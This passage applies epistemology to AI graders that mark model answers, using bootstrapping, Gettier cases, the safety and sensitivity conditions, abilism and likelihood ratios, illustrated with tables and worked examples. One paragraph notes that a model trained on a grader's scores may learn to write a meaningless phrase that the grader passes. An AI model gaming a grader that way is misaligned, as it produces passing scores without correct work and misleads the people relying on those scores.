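Other reliabilists accept that people can be justified without being able to show it. This position is *externalist* because it lets justification depend on facts the believer has no access to. Beddor defends it against the complaint that we can't tell whether our senses are reliable. He replies that if they are, beliefs based on them can be justified, even if a sceptic can imagine that they aren't. We may also be justified in believing that our senses are reliable, if that belief comes from a reliable process, such as remembering how they have performed.

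According to this reply, the user of the cheap grader may be justified in believing that answer 17 is correct, but not in claiming that the grader is reliable. The colleague with the labelled sample can justifiably claim both, and can also give other people a reason to accept the verdict.

Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman does. They agree that a reliable simulation can justify a researcher's belief in its results, even if the researcher hasn't first proved it reliable. But a researcher who claims that a method of checking the simulation is reliable must give reasons. Every such reason may depend on some other method, and they admit they can't say where this chain of methods ends.

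Most people who use an untested grader are in a worse position than Norman, because they have evidence against relying on it. Reliabilists usually accept that new evidence can defeat a justified belief. Suppose Alice sees a red vase in good light, and a friend tells her it is a white vase under red lamps. Her belief that the vase is red is no longer justified, even though the friend is mistaken. Someone who knows that 21 graders had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88 on the same benchmark likewise has a reason to doubt any grader they haven't checked. If they ignore it, their belief in a verdict may be unjustified even if the grader is excellent.

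### Checking a gauge by its own readings

If evidence of reliability is needed, it can't come from the grader's own verdicts. Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, who believes her petrol gauge without any prior reason to trust it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and that conclusion, she infers that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable.

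If the gauge is reliable, each of her steps seems to meet Goldman's conditions. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, since a broken one would have passed the same test. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, or the problem of easy knowledge. It affects reliabilism and any other theory that lets a source justify beliefs before we have reason to think it reliable. Theories that don't allow this risk leaving us with hardly any justified beliefs.

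One proposed diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge. Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis is that the readings alone do not make the gauge more likely to be accurate. Its accuracy seems more likely only once Roxanne treats her conclusions about the tank as established facts.

A user would repeat her mistake by taking the grader's own 690 passes and 310 fails as the correct labels, then finding that the grader agreed with all 1,000. Hardly anyone would do this openly, but using labels from a closely related model can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a second grader also gets 150 of the 1,000 answers wrong, including 144 that the first grader got wrong. The two will disagree on only 12 answers.

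| Source of the labels | First grader's apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own verdicts | 100% | 85% |
| A relative that shares 144 of its 150 errors | 98.8% | 85% |
| An equally accurate grader with independent errors | about 74.5% | 85% |
| Experts who make no mistakes | 85% | 85% |

Other models repeated Jev's most confident errors 96% of the time, which is an extreme case, not a typical rate for all errors. Unlike Roxanne's test, comparing the grader with a related model can produce evidence against it, but only where the two disagree. The comparison therefore misses the errors they share. Comparing it with the independent grader makes it look less reliable than it is, because the independent grader's own errors look like errors by the first.

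Vaugrante and Hagendorff did something like this in published research, taking most of their "correct" labels from the majority verdict of the graders they were testing.

Expert labels don't remove the philosophical difficulty, because the user has to trust the experts, and checking them would require another source. But experts who haven't seen the grader's verdicts can disagree with it on any answer, even one that related models all get wrong in the same way.

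### Reading an instrument or taking someone's word

A verdict looks like a person's statement, and people often accept statements without checking the speaker's record. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of a student who tells him that they are from Vermont. He assumes that the student knows where they are from and is being sincere. He argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't know what it tells us or be sincere about it. If he is right, a user can't trust a grader the way they would trust a colleague.

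A thermometer has no beliefs or sincerity either, yet people learn the temperature from it because its readings follow the temperature. Buyers rely on somebody having tested this. Ori Freiman, whom Magnus cites, calls beliefs acquired from conversational AI "technology-based", a third category separate from beliefs based on testimony or instruments. Ferrario and colleagues similarly adopt Ramón Alvarado's description of AI systems as "epistemic technologies", which extend a person's ability to find things out.

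Magnus doubts that testing chatbots can justify trusting them, as it can for instruments. You can test a source by asking it about things you already know. This works with people because someone who is reliable on those things is unlikely to become unreliable exactly where your knowledge ends. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 could give Magnus a good explanation of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. But when asked about the related, more obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it once named the philosophers behind it as James, Popper and Lewis. Magnus also thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that a chatbot's fluent, expert-sounding prose is no sign of truth.

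His warning about style applies to the explanations that graders write. His objection to testing is weaker for graders than for chatbots. He points out that a chatbot's accuracy depends on its version, the topic and the wording of the question, so no single figure can describe it. But a user can fix the grader's version and prompt, and can draw the labelled answers at random from the set that the grader will mark. The test then covers the same topics and kinds of answers as the verdicts the user wants to rely on.

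A grader used this way is much more like an instrument than a witness. Most people rely on thermometers they haven't tested themselves, and a user can likewise rely on someone else's test of the grader, as long as it covered the same version, prompt and kind of answers.

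## Check whether a correct verdict was correct by luck

A user may be justified in believing a grader's pass verdict that is correct for reasons unrelated to the grader's good record. Philosophers have argued about such beliefs since Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), and most deny that they are knowledge.

### The stopped clock

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he never counted them.

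In a simpler example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. They are right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most clocks work and this person had no reason to doubt this one, so the belief seems justified. Had they looked ten minutes later, they would still have believed it was noon and been wrong.

A grader's verdict can be correct by luck in the same way. Suppose a user tests a grader on several hundred labelled answers and it does very well. Overnight, a software fault makes it return "pass" for everything. The next morning, a model gets the earlier question about which number, multiplied by 7, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 29. The model correctly answers 25, and the grader passes it. The verdict is correct and the user has good reason to believe it, but the grader would also have passed a wrong answer, such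 as 21.

### Sensitivity and safety

Two conditions on knowledge try to say what is wrong with the belief about the clock. Both concern what would have happened in slightly different circumstances:

The **sensitivity condition** requires that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it by the same method. The **safety condition** requires that the claim be true in all nearby possibilities where the person believes it by the same method.

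Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition in 1981, and Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard later defended versions of the safety condition. A "nearby" possibility is one that could easily have happened. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Sosa and Williamson allow no false beliefs in any nearby possibility, while Pritchard allows a few as long as none is very close.

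A mathematical belief can be correct by luck even though it could never have been false. For example, 7 × 25 always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 29, so a belief in that fact could not be false even if it came from a coin toss. One solution is to consider the claim "the model's answer to this question is correct". That claim could have been false, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this one might have written 21. Williamson and Pritchard instead count false beliefs in other claims that the same method could easily have produced. If someone tosses a coin to choose between believing that 42 × 17 = 714 and that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the toss selects the first, their belief is correct by luck because they could easily have ended up believing the second, which is false.

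The table shows how both conditions apply to three correct verdicts on the remainder question, assuming that the model could easily have answered 21 and, for the comparison, that the evaluator shuffled the two answers.

| How the grader reached its verdict | What would have happened with a wrong answer | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes everything, so it passed 25 | It would have passed 21 | No | No |
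| It prefers whichever answer comes first, so it chose 25 over 21 | With 21 first, it would have chosen 21 | No | No |
| It worked out that 7 × 25 = 175, which leaves remainder 1 | It would have found that 147 leaves remainder 2, and failed 21 | Yes | Yes, if it would also catch the model's other likely mistakes |

A belief can be sensitive without being safe. Suppose the model's most likely mistake is 21, but it also sometimes writes 12. A grader that fails 21 but passes 12 could give the user a sensitive belief about 25, since the nearest way for the answer to be wrong is for the model to write 21, which the grader would catch. The belief would still be unsafe, because the model could easily have written 12 and the grader would have passed it.

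The reverse can happen if an evaluator's software always puts the better answer first. A grader that always picks the first answer is then right every time and couldn't easily have been wrong. Its verdicts are safe by the definition above, but they aren't sensitive. Hardly anyone would say a user learns from them which answer is better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* cites a similar argument by Kelly Becker that a safe belief can still be lucky if it comes from an unreliable process.

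Despite this, most philosophers now reject the sensitivity condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains why with the example of George, who knows that he has hands. His belief meets the condition, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. But he would not have noticed if a demon had taken his hands and made him think he still had them, so the condition implies that he doesn't know this hasn't happened. It seems absurd that George could know he has hands without knowing that no demon has taken them.

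The same problem arises with a grader. A user could know that an answer is correct without knowing that it isn't a wrong answer for which a hacker has faked a pass. The safety condition avoids this result when such an attack is a remote possibility. It is still worth asking whether the grader would have failed a wrong answer, since this exposes a grader that is right only because the better answer always comes first.

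### Reliable for the wrong reason

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) uses the safety condition to argue that a reliable machine-learning model can justify its users' beliefs without giving them knowledge. Its main example is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays, based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. The images of patients with Covid came from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The model learned to recognise signs of disease, but also differences between the collections, such as how much space there was above the patient's shoulders.

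The model did extremely well in tests, but some of its correct diagnoses may have depended on how the patient was positioned. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by making images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the model did worse on them.

Vandenburgh compares the X-ray model to the stopped clock, but notes that reading a clock is a good method that fails because of an accident, whereas luck is part of how the X-ray model works. He therefore also compares it to the Blue Bus case, in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. Anyone who blames the company has an 80% chance of being right but doesn't know that it was responsible, because they would have had the same evidence if another company's bus had caused the crash.

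A model can be very accurate using only this sort of evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always reports "healthy" is right 98% of the time. A grader that passes every answer will also be right most of the time when it marks a strong model. Even much better odds may not be enough for knowledge. A lottery ticket may have only one chance in ten million of winning, but philosophers commonly deny that its owner knows it will lose.

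A pass from the grader in the running example is better evidence than the company's share of the buses, because the grader's verdict on answer 17 depends at least partly on answer 17, while the company's share is the same whichever bus crashed. But the fact that 83% of the grader's passes are correct doesn't show which features of the answer led to this pass. A grader that reacts to length could have the same record as one that follows the reasoning.

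Vandenburgh also argues that we should trust a model only if we can know that its outputs are correct, because we need knowledge before we can stop checking something and act on it. He compares an unsafe model to a person who tells the truth 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. This standard is too strict for some uses. An editor deciding which answers to read first can sensibly start with the ones the grader passed, knowing only that 83% of them are correct. The argument is more convincing for a doctor treating a patient based on one passed answer.

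### When using an irrelevant feature does no harm

A grader can use an irrelevant feature and still give safe verdicts. Vandenburgh shows this with a toy model that determines whether *x* is 0 or 1. The model also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers that *x* is 1 if *z* is above 0.5.

This becomes a grader if *x* is 1 for a correct answer, *y* is 1 for a long one, and a *z* above 0.5 means a pass. The table compares this grader with an invented one that uses *z* = *x* + 0.6*y*.

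| Answer | *x* + 0.3*xy* | Verdict | *x* + 0.6*y* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1.3 | Pass | 1.6 | Pass |
| Correct and short | 1.0 | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| Incorrect and long | 0 | Fail | 0.6 | Pass |
| Incorrect and short | 0 | Fail | 0 | Fail |

Length affects the score under both formulas, so software that highlights influential features could flag length in both cases. But with *x* + 0.3*xy*, length only adds points to answers that would pass anyway, and the verdict is always right. With *x* + 0.6*y*, the grader also passes long wrong answers. So when it passes a long correct answer, that verdict is unsafe if the model could easily have written a long wrong one.

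This is why Vandenburgh treats the use of an irrelevant feature as a warning sign, not as proof that users lack knowledge. Someone who finds that a grader uses length still has to check whether length can cause the grader to pass a wrong answer.

### One valid proof among many false ones

Alvin Goldman's barn case, from 1976, involves a different kind of luck. Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance, he looks at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyes are working and he is looking at a real barn, but he would have believed the same about any of the façades. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn.

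A good grader can be in Henry's position. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and only one is valid. The other 99 read just as well, but each contains a false step of a kind the grader can't detect. The grader follows the valid proof line by line and passes it. It had good reason to, but it would have passed any of the others too, so the user doesn't know that this proof is valid. If the proofs came from a stronger model that almost never made that kind of mistake, the same grader, checking in the same way, could give the user knowledge.

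In Vandenburgh's medical version, a detector can distinguish Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. This hardly matters where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patients it diagnosed correctly could easily have had SARS instead.

The barns are also a problem for the sensitivity condition. Saul Kripke imagines that all the façades are green and all the real barns are red. If Henry had not been looking at a red barn, he would not have believed that he was, so his belief that there is a red barn is sensitive. His belief that there is a barn is not sensitive, because he would have believed it about a green façade. But it would be strange if he knew that there was a red barn without knowing that there was a barn. Likewise, if all 99 false proofs had numbered steps and the valid one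 didn't, the condition could allow a user to know that a proof is valid and has no numbered steps, but not that it is valid.

### Which errors matter

Most graders make mistakes on some answers, so the safety condition would be useless if every conceivable error counted. Vandenburgh argues that only errors likely to arise in actual use matter. People can't always recognise a skilful lie, or a mule disguised as a zebra, but they can still learn from what others tell them and what they see. Similarly, researchers have changed how a model classifies an image by altering a single pixel, but the possibility of such attacks prevents knowledge only where they are likely enough. An operator who can't make the model resistant to them can instead restrict access to its inputs.

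For example, a grader might pass any answer that contains a certain meaningless phrase. The user can ignore this weakness if the model being graded would almost never write the phrase. But if developers train the model on the grader's scores, it may learn to write the phrase, because the scores reward it. A correct pass could then be unsafe, even though the grader hasn't changed.

It is harder to say how likely an error must be before it matters. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. In the running example, an answer that passes has a 17% chance of being wrong. When the same grader marks the stronger model, which gets 90% of its answers right, the chance is about 3%. A threshold of 5% would make error a nearby possibility for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

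If a probability threshold were the only test of nearness, however, safety would come very close to reliability. A lottery player's belief that their ticket will lose would be safe, because a one in ten million chance of winning is below any reasonable threshold. If one company ran 99% of the buses, the belief that it caused a crash would also be safe, because the chance that another company caused it would be only 1%. Vandenburgh therefore needs something besides the threshold to explain why purely statistical evidence doesn't give knowledge.

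### What an edited answer can show

A user can test some of the nearby possibilities by editing an answer and grading it again. Suppose a correct answer passes with headings but fails without them, and repeated grading of the original shows that the change in verdict isn't random. Then the headings helped the answer pass, which is evidence that the original verdict was unsafe, because headings might also help a wrong answer pass.

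A grader that passes a correct answer but fails the same answer without headings has not necessarily passed the first version by luck. It might pass only answers that are both correct and well laid out. It would then never pass a wrong answer, so a belief based on one of its passes would be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Nozick's separate condition, that the person would believe the claim if it were true, covers this grader's fault. A user who relied on the grader would not meet that condition, because they would reject correct answers that lacked headings.

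The more direct test keeps the headings but makes the answer wrong. If the grader still passes it, and the model could easily have written that wrong answer, the original pass was unsafe. Vandenburgh describes the equivalent test for a model that identifies birds. If the model correctly recognises a gull over water, the tester replaces the gull with a warbler, keeps the water, and checks whether the model still reports a gull.

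When removing the headings from an answer doesn't change the verdict, the user has shown only that the verdict on that answer didn't depend on them. The grader may still favour confident wording or invented citations. Even if a user picks ten edits at random from a large collection and none changes the verdict, up to 26% of the collection could still change it, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 100 edits changes it, the limit falls to 3%.

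Users can also find realistic wrong answers by asking the model the same question many times. If it gives eight wrong answers in 20 attempts and the grader passes five of those eight, a pass on a correct attempt is unsafe. Someone has to identify the wrong answers first, so for a single question it is easier to check the original answer by hand. The method is more useful for a type of question that the grader will mark thousands of times.

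### Knowing the total without knowing about answer 17

A user can know roughly how many answers are correct without knowing whether a particular one is. In the running example, prediction-powered inference gave a score of 60% with a margin of error of six points. A different random sample would usually have given a similar estimate, and if only 400 of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the estimate would probably have been close to 40%. But answer 17 would have had a good chance of passing even if it had been wrong.

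The user doesn't know that exactly 600 answers are correct. Williamson makes a similar point about someone who judges a tree's height by eye. They can't know the height to the nearest inch, because they could easily have believed the same figure if the tree had been an inch taller. They may still know that it is between 40 and 80 feet tall.

The estimated score is also statistical evidence, and about one random sample in 20 would give an interval that misses the true score. But if the user doubles the margin and claims only that the score is between 48% and 72%, an interval that wide will miss in only about one sample in 10,000. Anyone who thinks that even this risk rules out knowledge would have to deny that most scientific measurements give us knowledge. The claim that answer 17 is correct has no margin to widen, so the user can only weaken it to "answer 17 is probably correct", which they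 may well know.

The user also can't believe every pass, because that would commit them to thinking that all 690 passed answers are correct, when their own figures imply that about 120 are wrong. The problem remains with a much better grader. If each of 100 passes has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%.

Williamson's answer to this kind of problem is that safety requires there to be no nearby possibility of error, which is different from a low probability of error. Small risks add up to a large one, but if no single belief has a nearby possibility of error, neither does the whole set. By this standard, a user can't tell from a 1% error rate whether a given pass is safe. A grader with that overall error rate could be wrong only about geometry, and so give safe verdicts on algebra and unsafe ones on geometry.

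### Disputes about the safety condition

Philosophers have no agreed way to measure how near a possibility is. Vandenburgh considers measuring how much the pixels of two images differ, but this gives the wrong results. A patient could easily stand a few centimetres to the left, which may change most of the pixels. An exact copy of a Covid patient's X-ray has the same pixels as the original, but a hacker is very unlikely to substitute it for a healthy patient's X-ray. Counting changed characters would work no better for text, because changing 25 to 21 alters one character and makes the answer wrong, while rewording the whole explanation alters hundreds and may leave it correct.

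Williamson doesn't think we can measure nearness independently of knowledge. He argues that in many cases we must decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief was safe. If so, the safety condition may describe what knowledge is like, but we can't use it to settle a disputed case, such as whether a fairly good grader's pass counts as knowledge.

Philosophers also disagree about how many nearby errors to allow. John Greco compares the lottery with Sosa's example of someone who drops a bag down a rubbish chute and believes that it will reach the basement. The owner of a lottery ticket can know that it will lose if a safe belief only has to be true in most nearby possibilities. But if it has to be true in all of them, the person at the chute may not know where the bag will land, since it could get stuck. Pritchard replies that a bag getting stuck isn't a nearby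 possibility in a normal chute, and that if it were, the person wouldn't know. Under the strict version, a grader's correct pass is unsafe if the work could easily have contained even one mistake that the grader would miss.

Other critics argue that people can know things even when their beliefs are unsafe. In Juan Comesaña's example from 2005, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a Halloween party down the left-hand road. The host doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees him, she will give him the same directions and the host will move the party to another house. One guest nearly dresses up as Michael but decides against it. Judy tells him to go left, and he seems to know where the party is. His belief is unsafe because if he had worn the costume, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

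*Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (Rohrbaugh and Neta, 2004) describes a man drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. He seems to know that the water is pure, although he could very easily have been wrong.

A user could be in a similar position. Suppose that if a budget request failed, an engineer planned to replace a careful grader with one that passes every answer. The request narrowly succeeds, and the careful grader passes a correct answer. Most people would probably say the user can know the answer is correct, even though the careful grader was nearly replaced.

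Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, thinks that neither Comesaña's case nor the poisoned water refutes the safety condition. In both, someone was in danger of error just before forming a belief, but the danger had passed by the time they formed it. By the same reasoning, a user who confirms which grader marked the answer need not worry that another grader nearly marked it instead.

This reply needs a limit. Once the model has written 25, it is also too late for it to write 21, yet a pass from a grader that passes everything is still correct only by luck. A defender of safety has to explain why the wrong answer still counts as a nearby possibility when the other grader doesn't. One difference is that the careful grader examined the answer and would have failed 21, while the grader that passes everything would have passed 21, a mistake the model could easily have made.

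Bogardus rejects the safety condition anyway because of his own counterexample, which Bogardus and Marxen defend against a critic in *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (2013). In contrast, *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues that the Halloween case doesn't refute Sosa's later version of the condition, but also that a true belief can meet that version without being knowledge. John Turri instead makes knowledge depend on whether an ability produced the true belief, so a belief that could easily have been false may still be knowledge.

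## Decide whether an unreliable grader's correct verdicts can be knowledge

When the grader in the running example marks a model that gets only 20% of its answers right, it passes 190 correct answers and 240 incorrect ones. A user who believes every passed answer is correct is right 44% of the time. On the majority view, knowledge has to come from a process that is right more often than not, so none of the user's 190 true beliefs is knowledge. John Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* (2015) that knowledge doesn't have to come from such a process.

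### The case for requiring reliability

Philosophers disagree about whether a justified belief must come from a reliable process, but nearly all who discuss the matter think knowledge must. Goldman, Sosa, Greco and Williamson accept some version of this requirement. A common standard for reliability, from William Alston, is that "considerably more than half" of the beliefs a process produces must be true.

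Few philosophers who think knowledge requires reliability argue for that view. According to Turri's *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* (2016), the main argument is the one Goldman gave for his theory of justification. The argument compares two lists of processes. Perception and memory are reliable and give people knowledge, while guesswork and wishful thinking are unreliable and don't. Goldman also held that knowledge requires justification, so the argument applies to knowledge too.

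Turri's alternative explanation is that perception and memory are abilities to detect or retain truths, and guesswork is not such an ability. We can't tell from Goldman's lists which explanation is right, because every ability on them is also reliable. To tell, we need an ability that usually fails.

### Abilities that usually fail

Turri argues that knowledge is an intellectual achievement, so it can come from an ability that usually fails, as other achievements can, unless someone gives a special reason to treat it differently. Ted Williams, whom Turri calls the best hitter in baseball history, never got a hit in much more than 40% of his attempts over a season. The ice hockey player Alexander Ovechkin scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots between 2005 and 2010, about one in eight. An eleven-month-old baby who lets go of the couch and takes two steps is still a very unreliable walker. Yet many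 of these hits and goals, and the baby's two steps, are achievements that come from real abilities.

Turri rejects the objection that such a success is just luck, replying that "unreliability does not equal inability". Williams may have been lucky that his ability succeeded on a particular swing, but he still hit the ball through ability. By contrast, an archer succeeds by luck alone if a gust of wind blows a stray arrow into the bullseye.

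Turri's theory, *abilism*, defines knowledge as true belief that manifests the person's cognitive ability. The ability may produce more false beliefs than true ones, though Turri suggests it has to do better than chance.

Dixon (2020) objects in *Reliable Knowledge* that some achievements do require reliability. To win an archery tournament, a competitor usually has to hit the target reliably, even if they seldom win tournaments. So Turri is wrong if he means that no achievement requires a reliable ability, and if he means only that some don't, knowledge could still be one that does. Turri had anticipated this objection and replied that achievements *typically* don't require reliability, in the way that humans typically don't have eleven fingers. Dixon answers that a few examples can't show what is typical.

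A reliabilist can add that even a poor hitter does some things reliably, such as holding the bat and swinging it. Someone who dropped the bat on half their attempts would get less credit for an occasional hit. Forming true beliefs might likewise be the part of knowing that a person has to do reliably. So the comparison with sport makes unreliable knowledge seem possible, but doesn't show that it is.

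### The most likely of many explanations

Turri's other argument concerns *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Biologists reason this way when they conclude that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor. Suppose one hypothesis has a 49% chance of being true, and each of its 51 rivals has a 1% chance. The first is by far the best explanation, although it is probably false. Turri thinks someone who accepts it, and is right, could know that it is true.

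Turri's example is Gregory House, the doctor in the television drama *House*, who usually makes two or three wrong diagnoses before the right one. In one episode, a mother asks why he thinks he is right this time, and he answers, "Same reason as last time." Turri observes that millions of viewers still accept that House knows what is wrong with the patient when he finally gets it right.

Dixon replies that House is good at thinking of diagnoses worth testing, but doesn't know a diagnosis is right until a reliable test or a successful treatment confirms it. Even before then, his last diagnosis usually rests on more evidence than his first, because failed treatments rule out some diseases and new symptoms point to others. His overall record may therefore make the last diagnosis look less reliable than it is.

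The example with 51 rivals avoids these complications but has another problem, which also arises with a grader. Suppose a user who can't do the arithmetic asks the earlier remainder question, whose answer is a number from 1 to 28. The model answers 25, and the grader passes it. Such passes are right 44% of the time. If the other 27 numbers share the remaining 56% equally, each has a chance of about 2%, so 25 is about 21 times as likely as any rival. By Turri's reasoning, the user could know that the answer is 25.

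But the user could instead ask whether the model's answer is correct. Now there are only two possibilities, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The evidence is the same, but the user has grouped the 27 rival answers into one possibility. Anyone who knew that the answer was 25, and not one of the other numbers, could deduce that the model's answer was correct. It would be strange if they could know this by deduction but not by asking directly.

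Turri warns against treating every question as yes-or-no, because people often ask open-ended questions, such as who committed a crime. This warning doesn't solve the problem, since any open-ended question can lead to a yes-or-no one, as the deduction shows. An abilist could accept that the user knows the answer to both questions, but would then have to say that someone can know an answer is correct when their evidence makes it more likely to be wrong.

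### Nine experiments on what people call knowledge

Reliabilists have often claimed that their theory fits how people ordinarily think about knowledge. Turri tested this claim in nine experiments with 1,262 people in all.

In the first, 113 people read about Alvin, who takes a series of vision tests. He learns from the results that about 10% of his visual beliefs are true in one version, and about 90% in another. People rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that Alvin knows this. The average was 4.86 for 10% and 5.27 for 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a third version, the statement they rated gave a percentage that didn't match the test results, and the average fell to 2.07.

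In the next four experiments, people had to choose whether Alvin "knows" something or "only thinks" it. The table shows how many chose "knows" when his belief was true.

| Source of Alvin's belief | Unreliable Alvin | Reliable Alvin |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 75% | 87% |
| Reading | 74% | 74% |
| Memory of what his wife told him | 86% | 88% |
| Memory of driving directions | 77% | 80% |

Each group had only about 30 people, too few for any single row to reveal a small effect. Across all rows, 78.4% of people said the unreliable Alvin knew, compared with 82.7% for the reliable Alvin. The difference is about four points, with a margin of error of ten points. Reliability may have had a small effect on these judgements, but not a large one.

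The remaining experiments were about Carolyn, who can sometimes read words that flash on a screen for 120 milliseconds. She gets 30% right in one version and 90% in another, while almost everyone else gets fewer than 1% right. This time the word is "corn", and she says "corn". In the sixth experiment, when Carolyn's success rate was 30%, about 80% of people said she knew the word if she was using her ability, but only about 25% did if she was guessing. Raising her success rate to 90% made no significant difference in either case.

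The seventh experiment also asked people whether Carolyn was right because of her ability or good luck. The odds of saying that she knew were about 38 times as high among those who credited her ability. In the eighth, people tended to agree that she would have recognised "bowl" if that had been the word. In the ninth, they accepted that she might have misread a different word, but still tended to say that she knew this one. This result counts against the safety condition as a description of ordinary usage.

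### What ordinary usage can show

These results weaken any defence of reliabilism that appeals to ordinary judgements. Turri calls them the final part of a conclusive case for abandoning reliabilism, but that is too strong, partly because the stories can be interpreted in other ways.

Carolyn may see 30% of the words clearly and guess at the rest. If so, her ability is very reliable when it works, and people who say that she knows aren't necessarily accepting unreliable knowledge. The story about Alvin is odd in a different way, because if only 10% of the beliefs he forms by reading are true, he has good reason to doubt that he has read his own result correctly. People may have overlooked this because they knew from the story that the result was accurate.

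Turri points out that all the beliefs in the experiments came fairly directly from perception or memory. People may expect more reliability from beliefs that rest on reasoning. A user who sees that an answer passed and infers that it is correct is reasoning, so the results may not apply to them.

Turri cites research by Colaço and colleagues in which people tended to say that someone who sees the one real barn among many fakes knows it is a barn, contrary to what philosophers had long assumed. Philosophers can reply that ordinary speakers use "know" too loosely. They may prefer a stricter concept of knowledge, but they can't then defend it by claiming that everyone shares it.

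### Two people who are often wrong

Dixon also tries to show directly that an unreliable ability can't give knowledge. In Dixon's example, Jessica is legally blind without her glasses. She can identify 25% of pictures without them, while people with similar eyesight manage 5%. She sees a reddish-orange blur and guesses that it is an orange, then the sun, then a piece of Lego. After each guess, someone gives her a clue about why she is wrong. She then correctly answers that it is a basketball. Dixon thinks she doesn't know this until someone confirms it.

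Jessica's failures may seem to come from a damaged ability, and 25% may be too low even for an abilist. Dixon therefore describes Ashley, a professional singer who can identify a single piano note by ear almost 50% of the time. There are 12 possible notes, and her wrong answers are always just a semitone off. Ashley hears a D flat and correctly says so. Dixon thinks Ashley doesn't know it is a D flat, and that only her unreliability can explain why.

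Another possible explanation is that Ashley lacks the belief that knowledge requires. If she knows that she is wrong about half the time, she may only suspect that the note is a D flat. Dixon also relies on his own intuition about the case, whereas most of Turri's readers said that Carolyn knew the word even though her success rate was only 30%. The two cases may differ because readers of Carolyn's story learn that her ability produced the right answer, while Ashley is still waiting to hear whether she is right.

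Ashley can know something less precise, namely that the note is within a semitone of D flat. Her record supports that claim every time.

Meeker (2022) argues in *Abilism Ascendant?* that Turri has failed to make the case for preferring abilism, a more modest conclusion than Dixon's. *Abilism, Ableism, and Reliabilism's Achievement Gap* defends abilism differently, arguing that reliabilism is ethically worse because it unfairly excludes some agents from knowing. Even if that is a good reason to be careful about denying that people know things, it doesn't help a user decide how far to trust a grader.

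### What the grader can do

The example grader passes correct answers about 3.2 times as often as incorrect ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.2. Statisticians call this figure the *likelihood ratio*.

The table compares four graders marking answers from the weak model, which gets 20% of them right. The strict grader has the rates that Chae and colleagues measured on fire-safety questions.

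| Grader | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Likelihood ratio | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 44% |
| Strict grader | 85% | 3% | about 26 | 87% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Always passes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

The example grader does better than chance. Of the 430 answers it passes, 190 are correct, compared with about 86 if it picked at random. The program that always passes can't detect correct answers, even when it marks a better model. If 90% of that model's answers are correct, 90% of the program's passes are right, so believing them is a reliable process, but the program's likelihood ratio is still 1.

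Abilism explains why the program's passes don't give knowledge even when they are nearly always right. Reliabilists who treat reliability as only one requirement for knowledge can also deny that the passes give knowledge, but they need a further condition to explain why.

For an abilist, a correct verdict is knowledge only if the grader's ability produced it, just as Carolyn had to read the word and not guess it. We can't tell from the grader's two rates whether that happened. Suppose the grader recognises some correct answers and passes each of the others at random 30% of the time. To pass 95% of the 200 correct answers, it must recognise about 186 and pass another 4 by chance. Nearly all of its correct passes would then come from its ability.

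Another grader with the same rates might look only for mistakes and pass any answer in which it finds none. It finds a mistake in 560 of the 800 incorrect answers and misses the mistakes in the other 240. It also wrongly finds a mistake in 10 of the correct answers. This grader passes both correct and incorrect answers because it found nothing wrong with them. An abilist could reasonably doubt that such a pass manifests an ability to recognise correct answers. The user would need to test the grader with edited answers to find out which kind it is.

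### If the user knows the 44% figure

A user who knows that only 44% of these passes are right, and has no other evidence about the answer, can't reasonably believe that it is correct, because it is more likely to be wrong. But they can reasonably believe that the pass has raised the chance of the answer being correct from 20% to 44%. They can also use the passes to decide which answers to check. An expert would have to read about 2.3 passed answers to find each correct one, compared with five answers chosen at random.

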